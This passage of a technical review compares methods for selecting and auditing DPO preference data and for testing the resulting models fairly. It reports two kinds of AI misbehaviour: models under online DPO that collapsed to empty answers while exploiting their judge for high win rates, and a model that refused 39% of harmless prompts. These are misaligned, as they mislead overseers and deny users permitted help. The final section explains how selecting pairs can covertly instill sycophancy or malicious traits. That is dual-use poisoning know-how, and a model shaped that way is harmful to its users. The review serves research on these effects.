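| Gao and colleagues | Model pool | GPT-4 | Six DPO models | Low held-out loss | DPO | 50% |
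| Qi and colleagues | Model pool | GPT-4 | Another DPO model | Smallest signed implicit gap | DPO | 10% |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Model pool | GPT-4 | Trained model and a validation model | Middle of two ranges | DPO, SLiC | 52–64% |

SLiC is another method that trains directly on preference pairs.

Win rates from different studies are not comparable, even on the same benchmark. Before preference training, Tulu-3-8B-SFT has a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 2.57% in Qi et al., 12.7% in Pan et al. and 18.10% in Xiao et al. The test setup changes the win rate more than data selection usually does, so only comparisons within a study are informative.

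### Which explanations fit

None of these studies varied all the relevant conditions, so the explanations below are inferences from comparing them.

Label noise explains part of the advantage of wide gaps. It is a weaker explanation for the results on average scores, where each pair consisted of the responses that one reward model scored highest and lowest out of five. Gao and colleagues argue that noise doesn't explain their results. They flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in the 7,000-pair dataset, and performance did not recover. But flipping every label helps only if more than half are wrong; if 30% were wrong, flipping would make 70% wrong. Their better evidence is that correcting only the UltraFeedback labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores improved performance by less than one point.

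Who wrote the responses doesn't explain whether large or small gaps work better. Models trained on their own responses did well with large gaps in Guo and colleagues' study and with small gaps in Yu and colleagues' study. But authorship does affect how much a model learns. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of their data on-policy, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

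The number of candidate responses per prompt may explain more of the disagreement. If a prompt's scores are normally distributed, the worst of 5 responses falls about 1.2 standard deviations below the average, the worst of 64 about 2.3 below, and the worst of 200 about 2.7 below. *Finding the Sweet Spot* reports that training works best when the rejected response is about 2 below. Guo and colleagues used five candidates, so keeping examples with wider gaps would bring the rejected responses closer to that point. Yu and colleagues used 64, so many of their rejected responses were beyond it, and keeping examples with smaller gaps could help. This explanation fits the results, but Yu and colleagues compared different prompts, not different responses to one prompt, and their filter also removed nonsense.

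Differences in model strength may explain several of these results. Prompts with low average scores did not hurt Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, larger Qwen models could use more of the hard pairs, and BeeS barely improved the length-controlled win rate of Deng and colleagues' largest model. But Yu and colleagues' filter helped a 70-billion-parameter model more than an 8-billion-parameter one. Stronger models may learn more from difficult prompts but gain nothing from incoherent ones.

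The choice between DPO and SimPO is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement, because the DPO studies disagree among themselves. Huang and colleagues also found that alignment potential worked best with both methods. The training objective can still change how useful a pair is, as MixDPO shows for close pairs. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes a method that gives pairs less weight once their gap under the model exceeds a margin. A margin that suited a dataset with large gaps led to repetitive text and much worse results on a dataset with small gaps. SimPO also has a target margin, so a developer whose selection method changes the distribution of gaps may need to retune it.

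### What each condition favors

- If the model has had only supervised fine-tuning and writes about five responses per prompt, rank the prompts by average score, keep the upper part, and pair the best response with the worst.
- If there are dozens of candidates per prompt, choose a rejected response about two standard deviations below the average instead of the very worst.
- If other models wrote the responses and the pairs already have labels, drop the pairs with the highest held-out loss. Keeping about half of the data has better support than keeping only the easiest or hardest tenth.
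- If the model is large or has already had preference training, remove less. Prompts that don't make sense are still worth removing.
- If many pairs are close but their chosen responses are good, use supervised fine-tuning on those responses instead of discarding them.

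## Finding wrong labels and wrong scores

Several selection rules seem to work partly because they remove pairs whose labels conflict with the scores. A developer can also look for these conflicts directly in a labeled dataset. A conflict may mean that the label is wrong, the score is wrong, or the two responses are about equally good.

### The Alignment Data Map's agreement measure

Lee and colleagues treat the scores of a prompt's responses as one list of numbers, $s$, and the labels as another, $y$, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two:

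$$S_{\text{corr}} = \frac{s \cdot y}{\lVert s \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of each response's score times its label. The denominator has one term for the scores and one for the labels, each the square root of the sum of their squares. For UltraFeedback, the labels are GPT-4's average grades, and the scores measure each response's similarity to GPT-4o's answer. Lee and colleagues treat a low ratio as a sign of a wrong label.

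In their published example, the question is who sings "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the film *Overboard*, and the answer must be short. The correct answer is LaVern Baker.

| Response | GPT-4's grade | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Cher, then an unrelated question and answer | 3.25 | 0.22 |
| LaVern Baker | 2.75 | 1.00 |
| Mr. Featherstone, then off-topic questions | 3.00 | 0.08 |
| Adam Sandler, with "Confidence: 70%" | 2.50 | 0.11 |

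GPT-4 ranked the only correct response third, so this is a real labeling error. The products of grades and scores add up to 3.98, and dividing by the two square roots, 1.03 and 5.78, gives a cosine of about 0.67. The grades and scores agree less than this moderate value suggests. Their ordinary correlation, which subtracts each list's average first, is −0.17, and their Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order, is exactly 0.

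Lee and colleagues chose the cosine because it does not depend on the scale of the scores. It does depend on where zero is, however, and that matters when every number is positive. Let $r$ be the ordinary correlation, and let $c_s$ and $c_y$ be each list's standard deviation divided by its average. The cosine is then

$$S_{\text{corr}} = \frac{1 + r\,c_s c_y}{\sqrt{(1+c_s^2)(1+c_y^2)}}$$

Only $r$ depends on whether the labels and scores put the responses in the same order, and it has little effect on the cosine when the values in either list are nearly equal. In the example, $c_y$ is about 0.10. If GPT-4 had given the same four grades in exactly the order of the scores, the cosine would have risen only to 0.74, and in the reverse order it would have fallen only to 0.62.

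Two lists of positive numbers have a cosine similarity close to 1 if the values within each list vary little, even when the lists rank the items in opposite order. For example, grades of 4.25, 4.5, 4.75 and 5 and scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84 have a cosine similarity of 0.996, although their Pearson and rank correlations are both −1.

This may partly explain why Lee and colleagues found the highest agreement in the high-average group, and they take that agreement as a sign of reliable labels. Prompts in that group have an average similarity of at least 0.81 and, if the published cutoff is a variance, a variance of at most 0.018. If GPT-4's grades for such a prompt average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the cosine cannot fall below about 0.97, whatever the order of the responses.

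Rank correlation avoids this problem, but it is coarse with only four responses. Random scores would exactly reverse the labels' order for one prompt in 24. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences, so a trivial reversal between two good responses counts as much as a serious one. It is undefined when all the labels or all the scores are equal, which is reasonable because there is no order to check.

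For DPO, a simpler check is to subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's in each training pair. The usual conversion of UltraFeedback would mark the Cher response as chosen and pick one of the other three as rejected. The scores support that label in two of the three possible pairs and contradict it in the third, where the rejected response is the correct answer.

### Training on the most and least consistent labels

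Lee and colleagues tested their measure by training Llama-3-8B on the 1% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest agreement and the 1% with the lowest. They trained on each set twice, once with GPT-4's labels and once with labels taken from the similarity scores. The table shows win rates against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Prompts and labels | DPO, MT-Bench | DPO, Evol-Instruct | SimPO, MT-Bench | SimPO, Evol-Instruct |
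|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 27.8% | 23.4% | 27.8% | 23.4% |
| Highest 1%, GPT-4's labels | 30.3% | 25.5% | 30.0% | 22.9% |
| Highest 1%, score labels | 29.4% | 24.8% | 28.1% | 24.5% |
| Lowest 1%, GPT-4's labels | 25.6% | 24.3% | 30.9% | 22.7% |
| Lowest 1%, score labels | 28.8% | 24.8% | 28.1% | 23.9% |

They write that score labels "consistently" gave better results than GPT-4's labels on the low-agreement prompts. But with SimPO on MT-Bench, GPT-4's labels did better, 30.9% to 28.1%. That 30.9% was also the best result in its column, which is the opposite of what the method predicts.

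The differences are also small compared with the noise. In the high-agreement set, the two kinds of labels should be nearly identical, yet the win rates differ by up to 1.9 points. Either chance produces differences of that size, or selecting by cosine let in prompts whose labels and scores are in different orders, and both explanations weaken the test.

The experiment on Preference-Dissection has a similar weakness. Score labels beat human labels on disputed pairs, but the results do not show that the disputed human labels were wrong. Lee and colleagues also trained a model on the pairs where people and scores agreed, about 68% of the dataset. If agreement identified the most reliable labels, this model should have done best, especially since its training set was about twice as large as the disputed set. Its win rate was 27.2% on MT-Bench, below both models trained on disputed pairs, and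 25.0% on Evol-Instruct, between the two.

### An audit of five open datasets

*When Data is the Algorithm*, from November 2025, reports a much larger check, which used FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to score both responses in every pair of five open DPO datasets. In the four general datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2), the chosen response had the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The scores matched the labels more often in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, whose rejected responses contain deliberately inserted bugs.

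FsfairX's training data included UltraFeedback, which shares many prompts with TuluDPO, so FsfairX is not an independent check on TuluDPO's labels. The audit may therefore understate how often a reward model without that overlap would disagree with them. The researchers also scored TuluDPO and ORPO with a Skywork reward model and found a similar distribution of score gaps, with more strongly negative ones.

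A reward model can disagree with a label because either one is wrong, so 70% agreement does not mean that 30% of the labels are wrong. Suppose the labels are right 85% of the time, the reward model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right for 68% of pairs and both are wrong for 3%, so they agree on 71%. They disagree on the other 29%. The label is wrong for 12% of all pairs and the reward model for 17%, so most of the disputed labels are correct.

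Dropping the disputed pairs would still raise label accuracy from 85% to 96%. Flipping their labels instead would lower it to 80%, because every label would then match the reward model's choice. Under these assumptions, flipping improves a dataset only if the scorer is more accurate than the original labels, while dropping can help even if the scorer is less accurate.

The training results support dropping the disputed pairs. The researchers removed them from each dataset and trained models based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The average score over 14 benchmarks rose in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. For the Llama model, it rose from 51.4 to 52.9 with UltraFeedback and from 54.0 to 54.9 with TuluDPO.

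Selecting pairs with large score gaps filters on both the direction of the gap and its size. A test on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with human labels, helps separate the two effects. Keeping every pair with a positive gap raised the average by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen, while keeping only the 40% of pairs with the largest gaps lowered it by 1.1 and 0.7. The second filter also removed more data, so the comparison is not perfectly fair, but it suggests that the direction of the gap matters more than its size. The paper calls the large-gap filter "RIP-style," although Yu and colleagues' RIP keeps pairs with small gaps.

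### Building a mixture from the audited data

The researchers then combined the five datasets into a mixture called UltraMix:

1. Keep pairs whose prompt a judge model rated "good" or "excellent" and harder than "very easy," and whose chosen response has the higher reward.
2. Drop the quarter of each dataset with the lowest chosen rewards. For the code dataset, keep only the top fifth.
3. Remove duplicate prompts, which leaves about 170,000 pairs.
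4. Add about 17,000 pairs, mainly math and code, and then 3,000 more that ask for information or reasoning, with slightly looser limits on prompt quality.

The resulting dataset has about 190,000 pairs, 81% of them from TuluDPO, and is 30% smaller than TuluDPO. All eight models tested had higher average scores when trained on it than on TuluDPO, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Leaving out the reward check lowered the Llama model's average from 56.0 to 52.9, below the 54.0 it reached with TuluDPO.

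The reward check was not enough by itself. With only this check applied to the combined datasets, the Llama model averaged just 51.7 and scored 13.8% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 22.7% for TuluDPO. This seems to conflict with the finding that the same check improved every dataset separately. The likely reason is that pooling the datasets changes the mix of tasks, and checking labels does not restore it.

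UltraMix's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers added math, code and instruction-following data after the first version did poorly on benchmarks for those skills, then reported results on the same benchmarks. They also credit the last 3,000 pairs with gains on nearly every test. But in the published composition, UltraFeedback's share falls from 9.2% to 4.4% in that step, which adding 3,000 pairs could not cause.

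### Estimating errors in the scores

Errors in a judge's scores limit how well an audit can find wrong labels. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents DS2, a method that estimates, without any human ratings, how often a judge's ratings are wrong. In one example from the paper, a judge gave the top rating to "Donald Trump has not been shot" as an answer to a question about his 2024 injury, while a person gave it the lowest.

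DS2 was designed for supervised fine-tuning data, where each example is one prompt with one answer. The judge rates each example from 0 to 5. The method then estimates a score transition matrix, whose entries are the probabilities of each rating given the true score:

$$T_{ij} = P(\text{rated } j \mid \text{truly } i)$$

DS2 estimates how often the judge makes mistakes without knowing any true scores. It compares the judge's scores for each example and its two nearest neighbors in an embedding space, then infers the error rates from their disagreements. This assumes that all three examples have the same true score, that the judge's errors on them are independent, and that the error rates are the same throughout the dataset.

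The case with only two ratings, 0 for bad and 1 for good, shows how. Let $w$ be the share of examples that are truly good, $a$ the chance that a good example gets a 1, and $b$ the chance that a bad one does. The probabilities that one, two or three neighbors all get a 1 are

$$m_1 = wa + (1-w)b, \qquad m_2 = wa^2 + (1-w)b^2, \qquad m_3 = wa^3 + (1-w)b^3$$

A developer can count all three in the data and solve for the unknowns:

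$$a + b = \frac{m_3 - m_1 m_2}{m_2 - m_1^2}, \qquad ab = (a+b)\,m_1 - m_2$$

If the counts are 0.62, 0.502 and 0.4406, the sum is 1.1 and the product is 0.18, so the two rates are 0.9 and 0.2. Assuming the judge is better than chance, $a$ is 0.9, $b$ is 0.2, and 60% of the examples are good.

Bayes' rule then gives the number of wrong ratings. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, 6,200 would have a rating of 1, and about 800 of those would be wrong. DS2 finds the 800 whose ratings agree least with their neighbors' and replaces those ratings with ones based on the neighbors' ratings. This tends to move rare high ratings towards the most common rating, so DS2 also limits low-confidence corrections.

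### Does correcting the scores help?

Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 examples selected from a pool of 300,000. Their method, DS2, also favors examples that differ from their neighbors, so the fair comparison is between the full method and a version without score correction. The figures are averages over five benchmarks.

| Judge | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
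| GPT-4o-mini | 60.2 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 60.7 | 61.1 |

Training on all 300,000 examples gave 57.7. Correction raised the average by 0 to 1.9 points across these tests and six more with two other base models. The individual gains are uncertain because one of the five benchmarks used only 200 questions, but their consistency suggests a small benefit.

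The check of the neighbor assumption is less convincing. For the Llama judge, the share of examples whose ratings were on average within a point of their neighbors' rose from 58.3% to 78.8% after correction. This was bound to happen, because the method replaces ratings with ones that match the neighbors'.

The assumption is weakest where correctness matters, because a true answer and a false one can be close neighbors, as with the two boiling points on Everest. The judge in this study rated rarity, complexity and informativeness, which are more likely to be similar among neighbors. DS2 also can't detect errors that neighbors share, such as scores that are too low across a whole topic.

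DS2 would also cause a problem on preference data. Its embedding covers the prompt as well as the answer, so a response's nearest neighbors would often be other responses to the same prompt. Correction would then pull their scores together and erase the gaps that preference pairs depend on. A developer could exclude those responses from the neighbors, but the paper doesn't test this.

### What to do when a label and a score disagree

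Before changing any labels, a developer should have people compare the two responses in a random sample of the disputed pairs, without showing them the label or the scores. With 200 pairs, the estimated share of wrong labels has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. At $0.67 per label, judging each pair once costs $134. If a quarter of UltraFeedback's 61,100 pairs were in dispute, judging them all once would cost about $10,200.

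The sample should also include some pairs where the label and the scorer agree, since both may favor the same superficial feature. The rest of the procedure depends on what the sample shows:

1. Use a direct test where one exists. Code can be run, and a program can check a required format. *RE-PO* (2025) describes an UltraFeedback prompt that asks for a single number from 1 to 14. The chosen response begins with the right number but adds a long series of unrelated problems, so a format check would reject it.
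2. Drop the pair if the score gap is small. The responses may be equally good, and neither label would teach the model much.
3. Relabel the pair only if the gap is large, a second scorer of a different kind also contradicts the label, and people sided with the scorers on most sampled pairs like it.
4. Send the pair to several people if the scorers disagree with each other, or if the pair belongs to a rare or important category that dropping would deplete. One person's judgment is too noisy to settle a close call.
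5. Drop the remaining disputed pairs, then check that this has not removed most of a task category.

The gap needed for relabeling depends on how accurate the labels are. If they are right 85% of the time, a calibrated reward model with independent errors must score the rejected response higher by more than $\ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73$ before the label is more likely wrong than right. At a gap of 4, the label has a 91% chance of being wrong. Labels are usually more accurate when one response is much better than the other, so a careful developer would set the threshold higher.

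Some training methods make these decisions automatically. RE-PO gave the label in the example above a confidence of about 0.037 and reduced its weight instead of dropping it. *PLC-DPO* (2026) considers that each label may be correct, flipped or a tie. It computes a separate loss for each case and combines them according to the model's own preference margin. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps full weight on labels the model agrees with and adjusts only the others. When the researchers flipped 10% to 30% of the labels, a judge preferred the model trained with this method to one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels.

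These methods avoid a separate audit, but they use the model being trained to detect bad labels, so they may also discount correct labels that contradict its existing tendencies. According to the theory behind the reliability-weighted method, any approach with only one label per pair can reliably identify flipped labels only when the true difference between the responses is large enough. The required difference grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs. A developer needs more labels for each pair that is closer than this.

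## Testing whether the selected subset is better

After choosing a subset and checking its labels, a developer still has to find out whether it trains a better model than other data would. Many published gains are hard to interpret because the researchers left out a comparison or chose settings after seeing the results. A fair test has nine steps:

1. Before training, write down the main benchmark, the selection cutoff and the smallest gain that would matter. Someone who tries ten cutoffs and reports the best one is partly reporting luck.
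2. Train on the selected subset, on random subsets of the same size, and on the full dataset. The random subsets show how much of the result comes from using less data, and the full dataset shows whether selection discarded anything useful.
3. Match the runs by epochs in one comparison and by training steps in another.
4. Use at least three random seeds for each training set, and draw a new random subset each time. A single run can fail or get lucky.
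5. Fix the checkpoint rule in advance, such as always taking the last one. Picking the checkpoint with the best test score inflates the result.
6. Use a judge unrelated to the scorer and to the model that wrote the labels or reference answers. Otherwise the trained model can win by matching the scorer's tastes.
7. Report raw and length-controlled win rates, along with the average length of the answers.
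8. Run capability and safety benchmarks, including harmless requests that an overcautious model would refuse.
9. Have people compare a few hundred pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which.

Comparing against a random subset does the most to prevent false conclusions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning, scored 62,562 reasoning examples for structure and trained a model on the highest-scoring quarter. The model averaged 69.5, the same as with all the data, and training on a random quarter gave 69.0, a difference well within the noise. Without the random quarter, the scoring method would have looked successful. The researchers had predicted that it would beat random selection by more than 2 points.

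The subset and the full dataset need to be compared at equal epochs and again at equal training steps, because smaller datasets give fewer updates per epoch. With batches of 64, one pass through UltraFeedback's 61,100 pairs takes about 955 updates, and one pass through a tenth of them takes about 95. With equal epochs, the smaller run may be undertrained. With equal steps, the model trains on each selected pair ten times as often and may overfit. If the subset gives better results in both comparisons, the length of training probably isn't the reason.

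A developer who selects data to save computing time should also count the time spent on selection. Qi and colleagues took 83 minutes to score the data, select a tenth of it and train on that tenth. Training on everything took 126 minutes, so using 90% less data saved only about a third of the time.

### How large the errors are

If each verdict is a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate $p$ on $N$ prompts is

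$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

A 36% win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of 1.7 points, so its 95% interval is ±3.3 points (1.96 standard errors). If two models with win rates near 36% had each answered a different set of 805 prompts, the 95% interval for the difference between them would be ±4.7 points.

They answer the same prompts, however, and tend to win and lose on the same ones. A paired comparison subtracts one model's result from the other's on each prompt, so the difficulty they share cancels out:

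$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

Suppose one model wins on 290 prompts and the other on 266, a lead of 3.0 points. If the first model wins on 102 prompts where the second doesn't, and the second wins on 78 where the first doesn't, the paired interval is ±3.3 points and the lead could be chance. If those counts are 62 and 38, the interval is ±2.4 points and the lead is significant. The win rates are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell the cases apart if a paper reports only win rates.

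Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. That makes ±3.3 points a reasonable guess for two models with win rates near 36% on AlpacaEval. Wang also separates two sources of noise. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Averaging over several answers reduces only the second, but in most of the comparisons the second was larger. These are Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, with a model that solves half of them:

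| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged over several answers | 4% | 8% |
| Paired | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged over several answers | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Averaging over neighboring checkpoints can also make a difference between training runs easier to detect. In one comparison of two runs on a software engineering benchmark, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. A developer could therefore use the average of the last five checkpoints as the fixed checkpoint rule.

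Even with pairing, AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are too few to reliably detect the gains that many selection studies report. At Wang's typical noise level, a true lead must be about 4.7 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 2-point lead with the same probability would take about 4,500 prompts.

Claims that a subset "matches" the full data need a different test, since a noisy experiment will often find no significant difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence bounds, which mark the largest difference researchers decide in advance to ignore. To show equivalence, the whole confidence interval for the difference must fall inside these bounds. With bounds of ±2 points, 805 prompts would not be enough even if the two measured win rates were identical, because the 90% interval normally used for this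 test would still be about ±2.8 points. The same study also runs its test on two samples from one model, where the true difference is zero. A similar check for data selection is to compare models trained on two random subsets and see how large a "gain" appears.

None of these intervals includes variation between training runs. If win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two training sets with three runs each has an interval of about ±2.3 points. The intervals also leave out error from the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that standard errors that ignored these two choices were 53% to 70% too small, so the correct ones were two to three times as large. Part of this error should cancel when one judge compares two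 similar models, and a developer can check this by repeating the evaluation with another judge and a reworded prompt.

With 400 human labels, a judge's measured 68% agreement with people has a margin of error of ±4.6 points. Since an agreement rate can hide a systematic bias, the developer should also subtract people's win rate from the judge's win rate on the same 400 comparisons. At 68% agreement, the margin of error on that difference is about ±5.5 points, which is small enough to detect a large bias but not a slight one. The comparisons should be a random sample. The label-saving method by Unell and colleagues may not suit this check, because people's win rate on the comparisons it picks may not be representative.

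### Random selection in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat*, from April 2026, applies several of these checks to selection during online DPO. In online DPO, the current model writes new responses at every step, a judge labels some pairs of them, and the model trains on those pairs. The researchers compared choosing pairs to label at random with active preference learning, which first selects the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those where the model's own responses are least probable on average. From these prompts, it then selects the pairs with the largest implicit reward gaps.

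Both methods had the same labeling budget and ran for 625 training steps, with three seeds per setting. The four models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following. The judges were a small DeBERTa reward model, the safety-focused Beaver-7B, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and GPT-5. The researchers measured each model's win rate against its fine-tuned starting point and its change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

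Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of task, model and judge. The table gives six of them, chosen to show the range of outcomes.

| Task, model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
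| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, DeBERTa | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model also took about 20 times as long with active selection (181 seconds) as with random selection (9 seconds).

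Active selection helped most clearly on harmlessness with Gemma-2B, where it prevented collapse. With random pairs and the Beaver judge, accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9, which is consistent with one run losing roughly 30 points and two barely changing. With active selection, all three runs kept their accuracy. The researchers suggest that active selection may reduce variance in fragile settings, but their other results are mixed. Active selection did much worse than random selection in the last row of the table, and on the same task with the Skywork judge, both methods had large average losses for two of the three models. With three seeds, one collapsed run can determine which method looks safer.

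Win rates often failed to reveal a collapse. In one Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps and 4 after 300. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. A Llama model trained with the DeBERTa judge answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election. In each setting, the same judge labeled the training pairs and measured the win rate, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's errors also scored well.

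The researchers tested only one active method and two source datasets, and they tested no model above 7 billion parameters. They say larger models might leave even less room for selection to help, or might behave differently.

These results don't directly refute filtering a fixed dataset. Such a dataset may contain wrong labels, nonsense prompts and poor responses from other models, and much of the benefit of filtering seems to come from removing them. In online DPO, the current model writes all the responses and the judge labels them only after selection, so there are no old labels to remove. Active preference learning also selects prompts where the model is uncertain, rather than good responses or reliable labels. A developer can filter a fixed dataset once and reuse the result, while online selection has to run again at every cycle. The experiment does weaken any claim that a selected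 subset is better when that subset was never compared with a random one.

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) choose which pairs to label when training reward models. Their goal is to rank every pair correctly, which is not the same as improving a language model's answers, so their methods favor near-ties. They request labels for pairs whose estimated reward difference could still be positive or negative. Once the whole confidence interval for the difference is above or below zero, another label for that pair is of little use, even if the interval is wide. Their methods needed fewer labels than earlier ones.

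### Topics that selection removes

An average win rate can hide a serious loss on a small group of prompts. If safety prompts make up 2% of a benchmark and the win rate on them falls from 50% to zero, the overall win rate falls by just 1 point. Similarly, if the scorer gives low marks to one kind of example, selection will remove most of that kind from the training data.

*DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) measured such a loss. The paper combined five safety datasets into a pool of 259,000 preference pairs and used several methods to choose 30,000. One method, DEITA, has a language model rate each example's quality and complexity. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first four columns give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better. MMLU tests general knowledge.

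| Training data | AutoDAN | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 51.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 69.0 |
| Random | 6.5 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 68.0 |
| DEITA | 24.4 | 21.0 | 4.0 | 31.5 | 68.5 |
| Selective DPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 68.5 |
| DOG-DPO | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 68.1 |

Training on the subset chosen by DEITA's ratings left the model much easier to attack than training on a random subset did. On XSTest, the model did worse than one with no preference training, probably because good refusals are often short and simple, so a complexity rating counts against them. DEITA did slightly better than random selection on MMLU, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have preferred it.

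Low attack success rates can be misleading, because a model that refuses too many prompts will also block attacks. Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, keeps the preference pairs with the lowest held-out loss. The model trained on those pairs blocked every attack on three of the four tests, but it also refused 39% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak.

### Selecting for coverage with DOG-DPO

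DOG-DPO chooses pairs that differ from one another. It needs no judge and no training run before selection:

1. For each pair, run both responses through the model and average each one's final-layer activations. Subtract the rejected response's average from the chosen one's. The result is a vector that roughly represents the direction in which the pair would push the model.
2. Find the 50 main directions among these vectors in the largest dataset. For each other dataset, find further directions that the first 50 leave out, so that a small dataset's special topics still count.
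3. Describe each pair by how strongly it points along each direction. Call this description $\phi_i$ and its length $q_i$.
4. Add pairs one at a time, favoring those that most increase the log-determinant of a similarity matrix $L$.

The entries of the matrix are

$$L_{ij} = q_i q_j K_{ij}, \qquad K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi_i - \phi_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For two pairs, the determinant is $q_1^2 q_2^2 (1 - K_{12}^2)$. If both lengths are 1, two near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.95 give a determinant of 0.10, and two dissimilar pairs with a similarity of 0.1 give 0.99. A second pair that repeats the first therefore adds little, however strong it is. The selection rule also puts a weight of 0.1 on the strength $q_i$ itself.

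Raising that weight to 1, so that only strength counted, made the model less safe. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 10.5% to 25.5%, and that of AutoDAN attacks from 2.9% to 21.4%.

Zhang, Nian and colleagues averaged the share of attacks that failed on two smaller models. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average was 96.6% with DOG-DPO, 81.1% with a random subset and 97.7% with the full data. For Gemma-3-1B, the corresponding figures were 77.3%, 69.2% and 74.4%. Selecting by reward model scores came close to DOG-DPO for Llama, at 96.0%, but was further behind for Gemma, at 71.7%. So a scorer doesn't always damage coverage, but its effect can depend on the model. Scoring the pool, selecting and training took about an hour for Gemma, while training on the full data took 6.5 hours.

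Comparisons with other subsets of the same size are the most informative because the models train for the same number of updates. All runs had three epochs, which gave the full-data models about 12,100 updates and the subset models 1,408, so DOG-DPO's lead over the full data on Gemma could reflect the length of training. The main runs used one seed, and the tests cover only safety data, where chosen and rejected responses usually differ sharply.

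With any scorer, the developer can take the simpler precaution of sorting prompts by topic, selecting within each topic instead of across the whole dataset, and comparing the mix of topics before and after. Small but important groups, such as safety prompts, should get their own test sets, because a general benchmark will contain too few of them.

### Traits that pass from the scorer to the model

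Selection can also change a model in ways that no one would notice by reading the chosen examples. Research on this grew out of subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, in which a model told to love owls writes sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers often comes to prefer owls too, although the data never mentions them.

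Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, produced similar effects just by selecting from an existing preference dataset. Their method, logit-linear selection, uses a system prompt $s$ that describes a trait. It scores each pair by how much that prompt shifts a model toward the chosen response:

$$w = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, s)}{\pi(y_l \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}$$

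Training on the highest-scoring pairs gives the new model the trait. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that models trained this way replied in a language absent from the selected data, and that the effect also appeared in models with different architectures.

This happens because most examples have a tiny positive or negative correlation with any given trait, and selection makes the positive ones add up. Suppose each pair pushes the model one unit in a nearly random direction, averaging 0.02 units toward the trait. Over 100 pairs, the push toward the trait is 2 units and the random part is about 10, which hides the trait. Over 25,000 pairs, the push toward the trait is 500 units and the random part is only about 158.

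Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to score 740,000 preference pairs and kept the top 25,000 for sycophancy or for malicious behavior. DPO on those pairs made models more sycophantic or more misaligned than DPO on 25,000 random pairs did. The effect also appeared in four models unrelated to the scorer.

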